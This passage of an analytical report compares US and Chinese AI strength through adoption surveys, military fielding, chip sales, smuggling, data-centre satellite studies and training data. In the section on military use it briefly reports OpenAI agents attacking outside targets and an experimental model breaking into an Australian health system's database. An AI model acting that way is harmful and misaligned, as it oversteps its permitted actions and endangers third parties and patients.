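| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Microsoft, early 2026 | Working-age people using AI | 31.3% | 16.4% |
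| CNNIC, June 2026 | People using generative AI | – | Over 50% |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each survey counts as use. In the SAS survey, more Chinese organisations were using generative AI, but slightly more American ones had fully implemented it. McKinsey found almost no difference between Chinese and North American organisations. Its Chinese respondents were more likely to use AI regularly only for work (25% to 15%), while its North American respondents were more likely to use it both at work and privately (42% to 31%).

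The ranking also depends on whether we compare rates of use or total users. By CSIS's calculation, China has about 4.4 times as many working-age people as the United States, so it has more users whenever its rate is above about 23% of the American one. At Microsoft's November rates, an American was 1.7 times as likely as a Chinese person to use AI, but China had 2.6 times as many users (150.4 million, against 57.9 million in the United States). At the early 2026 rates, with the same populations, China has 2.3 times as many. The rate is the better guide to how far AI has changed the average worker's job, while the total is more useful for judging the size of the home market and how much feedback developers can collect from it.

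CNNIC counted over 700 million users of generative AI in China in June 2026, up from 602 million at the end of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). Microsoft's rate of 16.4% implies about 160 million. The two figures are only a few months apart, so growth can't explain the fourfold difference.

Microsoft's method probably accounts for some of it. According to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), the company uses automatic usage records from more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for devices that run other systems. It tracks 19 AI tools and counts anyone who visited one of them at least once in the period. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the data have limited coverage of parts of China,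 which makes the Chinese estimate less certain. CNNIC's figure is also an estimate, according to 王's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026), and it is a share of the whole population rather than of people of working age. Neither source is disinterested, since CNNIC is an official Chinese body and Microsoft's business depends on AI adoption, as AP's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes.

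If CNNIC's figure is right, China may also be ahead per person, although comparing that figure with Microsoft's for the United States mixes two methods. The ranking by total users is much more reliable, because China has more users by either estimate.

Figures for firms vary just as widely within one country. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two of them. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, which covered 97 countries, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. Ramp, which handles payments for companies, found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. McKinsey's respondents work disproportionately at large organisations, which count as users even if only one team uses AI. For China, Ekonomist's *Çin yapay zekada hız kesmiyor* relays a figure of over 30% for AI use among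 large manufacturers. This isn't directly comparable with Ramp's 55.9%, which measures purchases by all kinds of firms.

Counting payments also misses companies that download an open-weight model and run it themselves. This matters most for Chinese models, because their developers give so many of them away. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, told a congressional committee that American companies earn far more direct revenue from the use of their models than Chinese companies do, but that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models (Chan, 2026).

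Chinese models have also gained ground on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models. Their share of its use rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that they took four of the top six places in April 2026. But OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the ranking is better evidence about cost-conscious developers than about the whole market.

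The use of a country's models is also different from the use of AI in that country. Airbnb's customer service relies on Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, but this adds to American fielded capability because Airbnb is an American company. CSIS warns that direct comparisons therefore credit the United States with success it partly owes to Chinese models. Alibaba may gain little in return. *Flooding the AI Frontier* says that when American hosting companies run Chinese open-weight models, the makers earn nothing and can't see how people use them. China's influence may be greater in countries such as Russia, Iran and Cuba, where American services face restrictions and AP reports rapid growth in the use of DeepSeek.

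None of these figures measures how much work the systems do. A person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as an engineer who runs software agents all day. In CNNIC's report, 76% of Chinese users had AI answer questions for them, by far the most common use. Measuring the work done would require records of how heavily each country uses its models. The number of copies that a country's chips can run limits how much work those models can do.

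China's advantage is clearest in industrial robots. In 2024 its factories had 2,027,200 of them, more than five times the American total of 393,700. A robot that repeats one programmed movement isn't using advanced AI, so this figure is mostly a count of machines that better AI could one day control.

### What armed forces can use

Military adoption is harder to measure than civilian adoption because the public evidence is mainly contracts, strategies and isolated examples. The Cipher Brief argues that an American lead of a few months is "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces take years to absorb AI and turn it into an advantage on the battlefield.

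That conclusion doesn't follow from slowness alone. The lead in fielding is

model lead + follower's absorption time − leader's absorption time.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead. If both forces need three years to put a new model into service, the leader still fields it seven months earlier. If the follower needs only two years, it fields an equal model five months before the leader does. A short lead therefore loses its military value when the two forces' fielding times differ by more than the lead, or when they replace their models so rarely that chance decides which has the newer one.

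Such differences are plausible because most of the delay has little to do with the model. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted operational use. A force needs clean operational data, secure places to run the model and clear rules on who may act on its advice before it can rely on AI. It also has to connect the model to command systems that were not designed for it, and its staff have to learn when to trust the output. Kahl and Mitre add in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that American security agencies buy slowly, resist changes to how they work and do not get early access to the newest models.

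However, a force has to do much of this work only once. If it has already cleaned its data and connected its command systems, it may be able to switch to a better model after a few months of testing. A lead of a few months in models would then matter again. The claim that such a lead is meaningless therefore fits the first adoption of AI much better than later upgrades.

Problems with contracts or communications can also keep a country's armed forces from using its best model. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, under a $200 million contract from July 2025. The Pentagon later designated it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic sued. If such a dispute removes the leading supplier, the capability available to the armed forces depends on the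 best model from another supplier. In Epoch's August data, OpenAI's best model was less than a month behind Anthropic's, so the loss in quality would have been small, but the armed forces would have to redo some of the work of connecting a model to their systems.

OpenAI's Pentagon contract allows access only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so troops can't build its models into weapons or sensors, and an enemy could cut the connection. The US Army began a project in March 2026 to develop AI that works without reliable communications, but it is still at an early stage. Open-weight models don't depend on a supplier's cloud, but the strongest ones are far too large for a drone's computer. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Small models that run on local hardware would be a better basis for comparing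 AI in drones than the frontier models that top general rankings.

It isn't clear that China absorbs AI faster. Kahl and Mitre see a structural advantage in its policy of civil-military fusion, which obliges companies to support the armed forces. The Cipher Brief goes further and claims that China could put its technology sector to work for its military "tomorrow". But the power to command companies is little evidence that China's armed forces have the clean data, trained staff and working command systems they also need. The site mentions autonomous drone programmes, but its only specific example of Chinese forces using DeepSeek is in military healthcare. To estimate the follower's absorption time, an assessor would want the dates on which particular units received a system and began to use it in exercises or operations.

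Cyber operations are the strongest counterexample to the claim that short leads don't matter. A model that finds and exploits software faults needs no new aircraft or sensors, and an agency that already conducts hacking operations has the staff and legal authority to use it. OpenAI's accidents show that an intrusion can take little preparation and no military procurement. Its agents attacked outside targets in July 2026, and Rai reports that an experimental model also got into an Australian health system's database. An intelligence service would need more preparation because it has to reach a chosen target and avoid detection, but it wouldn't need years.

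AISI found that open-weight models lag by roughly four to seven months in hacking. If American and Chinese agencies could each use their own side's best model on the day it was ready, the Americans would have an advantage for about that long. If the American agencies had to wait three months for access, their advantage would last only one to four months. Restricting public release can help the leader in this case, provided that its own agencies are among the selected users. It can keep advanced hacking tools from the public while defenders look for the faults those tools could exploit and repair them.

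### Schemes that combine several kinds of lead

Kahl and Mitre's scheme, first set out in *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, divides the competition between the United States and China into five races: to innovate, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, to shape the world's AI infrastructure, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. They think the United States may have a narrow lead in innovation, but that its position in the other four is much more precarious.

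The scheme is useful because it keeps a lead in models from being treated as a lead in everything else. But it has no common unit, and the evidence for its verdicts is uneven. The robot figures support its verdict that China is ahead in manufacturing, but CSIS finds it unclear whether China has any advantage in adoption across the whole economy. The safety race also differs from the others because both countries can lose it together, and neither gains by cutting more corners than the other.

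Kahl and Mitre quote a rare numerical test for AI infrastructure. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the United States would be winning if 80% of the world used the American "tech stack", meaning everything from chips to models. Many users would be hard to classify. A company that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips in an American data centre uses both Chinese and American technology, so the result depends on which layer the assessor counts.

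Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND extends the scheme in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026). He calls the five races a pentathlon and borrows a distinction between a sprint to advanced AI and the marathon of adopting it afterwards. He argues that the winner of the marathon will be the country or company that accumulates the largest *net* benefit, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

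Suppose one country gets advanced AI a year before another and gains 100 units of benefit from it each year, but loses 40 to accidents. The second country gains the same 100 and loses only 20. It starts 60 units behind, catches up by 20 each year, and draws level after three years. These numbers are invented. Jackson's own scenarios are also hypothetical, and they assume large benefits and vary only the risks. His argument suggests that assessors could also measure how well companies control the systems they adopt. He cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. By this standard, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could improve OpenAI's position in the marathon even though it slows the company in the sprint.

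An article in Lawfare objects to the race metaphor because AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. This objection applies less to Jackson's version than to the original, since net benefits can accumulate without a finish line. However, Jackson's version does not specify how to weigh a gain in military power against a gain in productivity.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, come closer to a formula. They compare AI with air power, where a country's strength depends on the generation of its aircraft as well as their number, and propose four measures of national power:

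1. the computing power available to run AI, in zettaFLOPS (units of 10^21 operations a second);
2. the number of frontier models in the newest generation;
3. the number in the last three generations;
4. the number across all generations.

They add two ratios for sovereignty, the share of this power that a country controls itself. The first divides the country's own computing power by the total it uses. The second divides the number of its own frontier models by the number it uses, for each generation. A country that uses 10 zettaFLOPS and rents two of them abroad scores 0.8 on the first. If one of the four newest models it uses is its own, it scores 0.25 on the second.

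Clancy and Naugle describe all these measures as notional. The first counts the chips that could run AI, whether or not anyone is using them, so it measures reserves rather than fielded capability. The other three treat models too much like aircraft. A second fighter adds to a fleet even if it is identical to the first, but a developer can copy one good model onto every chip it has, so a second model of equal quality mainly protects against losing the first. The three counts also overlap, because a model in the newest generation appears in all of them. The step between generations has no defined size either, so a six-month lag could appear as a whole generation or as no gap at all.

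The sovereignty ratios are more useful, particularly for judging what a country could still do in a crisis. They fit the case of Chinese engineers renting servers in Malaysia, because another government could cut off the supply, but they work less well for open-weight models. A customer of a cloud service can lose access overnight, whereas Airbnb could keep running its copy of Qwen if China stopped publishing its models. Sequoia Capital says that products Western companies had already built on Chinese models would probably keep working in that case, but would fall behind as newer models appeared elsewhere. The ratio for models would be more informative if it distinguished foreign models that a country can keep from those that a supplier can withdraw.

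## Counting chips and computing power

Outsiders can count chips better than any other part of an actor's reserves, because few companies design them and most of those companies publish their revenue. An assessor estimates how many chips each designer has sold, converts them to a common unit, and then works out who owns them, who uses them and where they are. Epoch AI publishes datasets on sales, owners, users and imports. Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 15%, largely because they stop at different steps of this count.

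### Estimating sales and converting them to one unit

Most AI chip designers don't disclose how many chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch infers the numbers from other evidence. For Nvidia and its American competitor AMD, Epoch divides the company's revenue among its chip models, then divides each model's revenue by its price. For example, AMD's main AI chip of late 2024 cost $10,000 to $15,000, so quarterly revenue of $1.8 billion would mean 120,000 to 180,000 chips. For the TPUs that Google designs, Epoch uses the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges their production. For Amazon, it starts from two data centres that hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and assumes that this is roughly half the total.

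Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, publishes less, so You and colleagues combine other analysts' estimates. Their totals are about 450,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. The US Commerce Department put the 2025 figure at only 200,000, possibly because it counted only the chips that Huawei could make without foreign parts.

Epoch then repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain price, share and quantity, and reports the median result with the range that contains 90% of the results. It estimates that all the AI chips the main designers sold up to the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. That total leaves out several smaller Chinese designers, older chips and unsold stock. Nvidia alone had $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025.

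The unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which Epoch AI defines by rated speed:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed / H100's peak 8-bit speed).

A chip's 8-bit speed is the number of operations it can perform per second on numbers stored in eight binary digits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 per second. The conversion considerably changes the assessment of China's chips, as these figures from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* show.

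| Chip | Number that China acquired | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |

China bought more than twice as many H20s as 910Cs, but the 910Cs have more than twice the rated computing power.

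Mixing 8-bit and 16-bit figures can double or halve an estimate of total computing power. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 × 10^21 operations a second at the end of 2025. That total is equivalent to about 800,000 H100e if the operations are 8-bit, but 1.6 million if they are 16-bit, because an H100 performs 16-bit operations at half the speed.

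The unit also suits training better than inference. When a chip runs a finished model, it often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving models, although it counts as only 0.15 of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a newer index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The rated speed of Chinese chips may overstate their performance even in training, because Epoch AI finds their software unstable and poorly documented.

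### Owners, users and locations

Epoch AI estimates who owns chips mainly from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides this half among Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which analysts call hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. It bases the split on analysts' estimates, which it checks against each company's spending on equipment. It also allows for discounts. If large customers buy half of all chips and pay 10% less than everyone else, each dollar buys them about 6% more chips than it would at the average price.

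Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad. Chips that Epoch can't trace go into a category called "Other", where mistakes are hard to spot. Until April 2026, that category mistakenly included about a million H100e already assigned to Oracle, almost as many as Epoch credited to all Chinese companies together.

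Owners may rent their chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so Epoch's owners dataset lists most of their computing power under Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. The users dataset starts from developers' own figures for electrical power where they exist. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into about 1.7 million H100e. Google and Meta also use chips for search, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers, so Epoch is much less certain how many their AI laboratories have. The users dataset so far covers five American developers and no Chinese ones.

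Epoch AI combines customs records with domestic production figures to work out where chips are. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Like any count by location, the 10% leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Customs records don't always agree. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

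Another approach is to list individual AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that 75% of their total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. Such a list is only a sample, and the shares depend on how complete it is for each country. If China had 10% of the world's chips, and the researchers found 30% of those but only 20% of the rest, China's share of the sample would be 14%. The list could also understate China's share. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's data on AI clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

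### Why China's share can be 5% or 15%

The published shares are easier to reconcile if we add up the Chinese total one source of chips at a time. The table shows estimates for the end of 2025, using Epoch's for official purchases, Huawei and smuggling, and ChinaTalk's for the smaller designers and rented chips.

| Source of chips | Added (million H100e) | Running total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
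| Official purchases from Nvidia and AMD, and Huawei's chips | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5–6% |
| Smaller Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head | 0.2 | 1.3 | 6% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.7 | 2.0 | 10% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 | 3.0 | 15% |

The running total after adding smuggled chips counts what is physically in China, and it agrees well with Epoch's 10% estimate from customs and production data. ChinaTalk's total is slightly lower, at 2.8 million H100e, because it assumes less smuggling. ChinaTalk calls this about an eighth of the world's computing power, though 2.8 million out of 20 million is nearer a seventh. A colleague made a separate estimate based on the computing power that Chinese models would need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging but partly luck, since the 90% range for the first estimate alone runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

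Nobody can observe smuggling directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. One starts from the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which total about 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of that total comes from two cases, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and one concerning the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch discounts the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling and scales the result up to about 530,000 H100e.

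Epoch's other method multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives about 700,000. The two methods combined give a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate. If investigators caught 10% of smuggling, the same evidence would imply eight times as much smuggling as if they caught 80%.

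Estimates of computing power depend on the mix of chips as well as their number. Epoch's count of smuggled chips is only 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its total in H100e is 47% higher, mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. One of these, the B200, counts as 2.5 H100s. New evidence can also change the estimates substantially. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

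Rented chips are the largest and least certain addition to China's total. ChinaTalk estimates them at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, and the biggest item is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The four main American cloud companies wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. China's share would be about 11% if smuggling and rental were both at the bottom of their ranges and about 23% if both were at the top.

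ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This objection is not very convincing, because chips exchange most of their data during training with other chips on the same site, and engineers in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a result. Distance matters more if a developer tries to combine small batches of rented chips in several countries.

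Measured by power draw, China's share is about 11%, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Huawei's CloudMatrix system performs 2.6 times fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's comparable system, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. If the chips that Chinese companies own were all that inefficient compared with the rest of the world's, 5% of the computing power would draw about 12% of the electricity:

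(0.05 × 2.6) / (0.05 × 2.6 + 0.95) = 0.12.

The real mix is more varied, but inefficiency alone could explain the gap between 5% and 11%, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Epoch has missed half of China's chips.

RAND's 2025 comparison put China's share at about 12%, which is between the figure that counts only chips inside the country and the figure that also counts rented chips. The comparison's date may also matter, since Epoch finds that the share of chips Chinese companies own has fallen over time.

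The 16-to-1 ratio from 80,000 Hours would give China about 6% of the world's computing power if the two sides held all of it. This is close to Epoch's figure for ownership, but the match is a coincidence, because the ratio covers only the chips that laboratories own or rent. Epoch's five American laboratories used about 6.1 million H100e in December 2025. A sixteenth of that is 380,000, only about a seventh of ChinaTalk's total for China. The ratio refers to late 2026, so Chinese laboratories may have had a larger share a year earlier. Even so, the comparison suggests that most Chinese computing power is not used by the laboratories that build the best models.

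### Stockpiles of chips and parts

Chip designers record a sale when they deliver a chip to their immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can pass before the chip runs in a data centre. Epoch's newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes a delay of one quarter and estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, compared with 20 million sold. The difference of 4 million is larger than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

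Most of these chips are on their way into use, and nobody is stockpiling them for a crisis. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, probably had about 79,000 not yet in use at the end of 2025. Epoch thinks CoreWeave bought them only about five weeks before it needed them, because each chip costs $30,000 to $40,000 or more and earns nothing in storage.

Parts for chips are closer to a true stockpile. An advanced AI chip needs at least one die, the piece of silicon that performs the calculations, as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the die with data fast enough to keep it busy. A manufacturer then has to join them in a process called packaging. The scarcest of these sets the limit:

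finished chips = the smallest of (dies / dies per chip), (memory / memory per chip) and packaging capacity.

Huawei has a large stockpile of dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher in computing power and AI policy, estimates that it obtained about 3 million from TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and that they are equivalent in computing power to about a million H100s. Each 910C chip contains two dies, so 3 million dies would make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to about 1.15 million H100s at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. Losses in assembly would bring the total closer to Heim's figure.

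We can't add the whole million to the Huawei chips in the table, because Huawei has already used some of the dies. If the dies for all 650,000 of the 910Cs came from this store, Huawei has used 1.3 million, and the remaining 1.7 million would yield about 650,000 H100e. More would remain if many of the dies in the 910Cs came from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC makes Ascend dies, but that many are defective.

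Memory is probably the tighter limit. Suppose Huawei had dies for 850,000 chips but memory for only 300,000. It could finish only 300,000 chips until it got more memory, however many dies it had. An assessor who counted 850,000 chips would overstate Huawei's usable reserves almost threefold.

Stockpiled memory can make a large difference to how much computing power a chipmaker produces. Epoch AI finds that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these gaps suggest that Huawei could produce only about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch forecasts just under 4%, presumably because Huawei can still draw on foreign memory it acquired earlier. By 2028 the gap in memory should narrow to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, which would leave Huawei at about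 1% if it has no foreign memory. Huawei's relative output could therefore fall even as Chinese memory production improves. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, Epoch thinks it would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Stored chips and dies also lose value with age, mainly because everyone else acquires better ones. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world total grows at the same rate, a fixed stock that makes up 5% of it today will make up 2% in a year and less than 1% in two. New chips are already replacing old ones quickly. Nvidia sold very few Blackwell chips before the last quarter of 2024, but a year later two Blackwell models, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for about 40% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch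 coming?* The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the older H100 had dropped below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026.

An older chip still does as much work as it did when new, and Epoch assumes that CoreWeave will retire none in 2026 because customers still want them. Keeping old chips is a greater disadvantage where electricity is scarce. Including their share of server and network equipment, an H100 uses about 1,470 watts and a B200 about 2,080 watts, but the B200 does 2.5 times as much work, so a data centre with a fixed power supply could gain about 77% more computing power by replacing its H100s with B200s. Storing dies is worse than running old chips, because stored dies lose relative value while doing no work. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as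 Huawei's best, and expects the gap to reach 17 times by 2027.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, published in November 2026, examines a Huawei data centre near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. It is a good test of how much outsiders can learn about a site when its owner discloses little. The study uses satellite images of the cooling equipment, which has to remove the heat that the chips produce, to estimate the electrical power of the computers inside. It combines this estimate with company statements and the speed and efficiency of the chips that Huawei probably installed, Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs.

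The images also help show when a building began operating. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch didn't count it as fully operational. By May the fans were turning, which left coloured streaks in the images, and cars were parked outside.

| Date | Buildings in operation | Computing power (H100e) | Power of computing equipment (MW) |
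|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 | 87 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 104,000 | 216 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 5 | 141,000 | 351 |

In August 2026 the Horinger site had about 476 H100e per megawatt. Epoch's figure for the data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, is 864, so Horinger needs about 1.8 times as much power for the same rated computing power. Comparing the two sites by megawatts alone would therefore overstate Huawei's relative computing power.

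Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The gap can also be measured in time, as it was for models. Epoch AI lists a Google site at Papillion as the largest in August 2024, with 80,000 H100e, a level Horinger reached two years later. That lag is far longer than the four to seven months between the best Chinese and American models. However, it comes from a single site, and Chinese developers can also rent chips in larger data centres abroad.

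The projection for 2028 shows that newer chips aren't always more powerful or efficient. Epoch assumes that the fifth building will have room for 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and that about 76% of its racks will be occupied, the reported average for the area. These 76,000 chips would add only 37,000 H100e, or about half an H100 each, which is less than a 910C provides. They would also add 135 megawatts of power demand, so the newest building would provide the least computing power per megawatt. The result depends on assumptions such as the chip type and occupancy rate, and a different mix of chips in the older buildings would also change today's total.

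Horinger's 81,000 H100e equal only about 4% of the chips that were in China at the end of 2025, so this one data centre can't establish the national total. But the method gives an independent check on estimates from sales, and Epoch could repeat it at other sites. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at another data centre in Inner Mongolia. At Epoch's conversion rate, they would equal about 80,000 H100e, roughly the same as Horinger.

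### Concentration and the leading companies

A country's total computing power is a poor guide to the largest project it can undertake, because more chips shorten a training run only if one developer can use them together. Suppose one country has 3 million H100e, divided equally among ten companies, and another has 1.5 million, of which one company controls a million. The first country has twice the total, but each of its companies has only 300,000 H100e, less than a third of what the second country's largest developer has.

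Smuggled chips are hard to pool. Some Chinese sellers described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and Nvidia wouldn't repair a large cluster of smuggled chips. A government could order companies to share their chips, but it would have to combine Nvidia and Huawei chips that run different software and are in data centres far apart. It could more easily give each company a separate experiment or use some of the chips to serve users, which would free better clusters for training.

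American computing power is already much more concentrated. OpenAI alone used almost as much at the end of 2025 as there was in the whole of China. These are Epoch's estimates for the five leading American developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Computing power in use (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
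| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's narrow lead over Google DeepMind is uncertain because it depends on how much of Google's 5 million H100e DeepMind uses. Epoch guessed in its newsletter that the share was slightly under half, but the figure in the table is nearer a third. Together, the five developers used about 38% of the world's operating computing power. The rest went to other developers, cloud customers and products such as advertising systems. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects more concentration, with the two or three largest developers each reaching a 15–20% share. OpenAI's share of operating chips was about 11% at the end of 2025.

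These totals cover research, training and service to customers. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers and half for research and development. If the same split applied to the year-end total, OpenAI would have about 870,000 H100e for research and development. Only part of this goes into the final training of a new model, and in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments.

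Epoch's announcement doesn't give the same split for the other four companies, although the split could change their ranking. If SpaceXAI used 80% of its computing power for research and Anthropic 40% (both percentages are invented), each would have slightly under 500,000 H100e for research, even though Anthropic's total is almost twice as large. The split matters for a company with many customers, because it can't move chips from service to research without raising prices, slowing its service or turning customers away.

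The ranking by computing power also differs from the ranking by capability. Anthropic was third in computing power in December 2025, probably behind Google, but six months later it released the model with the highest score on Epoch's capabilities index. Anthropic's total has since changed, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, so some of the computing power SpaceX owns counts towards its competitors' totals when measured by use.

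## Assessing data and electricity

National totals of data and electricity mislead more easily than totals of chips because they mostly count things that AI developers can't use. Street camera footage doesn't help a model learn to program, and a data centre can't run on electricity that a steelworks is already using. An assessor has to find the usable part of each total and then determine whether developers are short of it.

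### Four stocks of data

Public text is writing that anyone can collect from the open web. Analysts count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens, excluding text too poor to train on and allowing for good text to be used more than once. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Rivals can collect most of the same text, so it gives nobody much of a lead.

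Public text keeps its value fairly well, but the supply grows slowly. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported in 2024 that the data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year and the data used for training by 200%. At that rate, the amount used grows tenfold in about two years, so a tenfold error in the estimated stock would move the date of a shortage by only about two years. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained models on unusually large amounts of text relative to model size.

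Proprietary records include hospital files, company emails and posts inside closed apps. Their owners can count them, but outsiders usually have to guess how many there are from the number of customers or users. A rival has to get permission to use them, buy them or steal them. Some records lose value much faster than others. An archive of diagnoses and outcomes could stay useful for decades, while a company's price lists may be out of date within months.

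Purpose-made tasks and expert demonstrations are the main material of post-training. A demonstration shows the model a good solution, and a task gives it a problem with a way of scoring its attempts. Counting tasks overstates the stock, because a task's value depends on the model. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, explain the usual open-source method. The model attempts each task several times, often 8 or 16, and the system calculates

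advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score of the group.

Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and suppresses those with a negative one. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If a model has the same chance p of solving a task each time, the probability that 16 attempts all succeed or all fail is p^16 + (1 − p)^16. That is 19% when p is 90%, and 85% when p is 99%.

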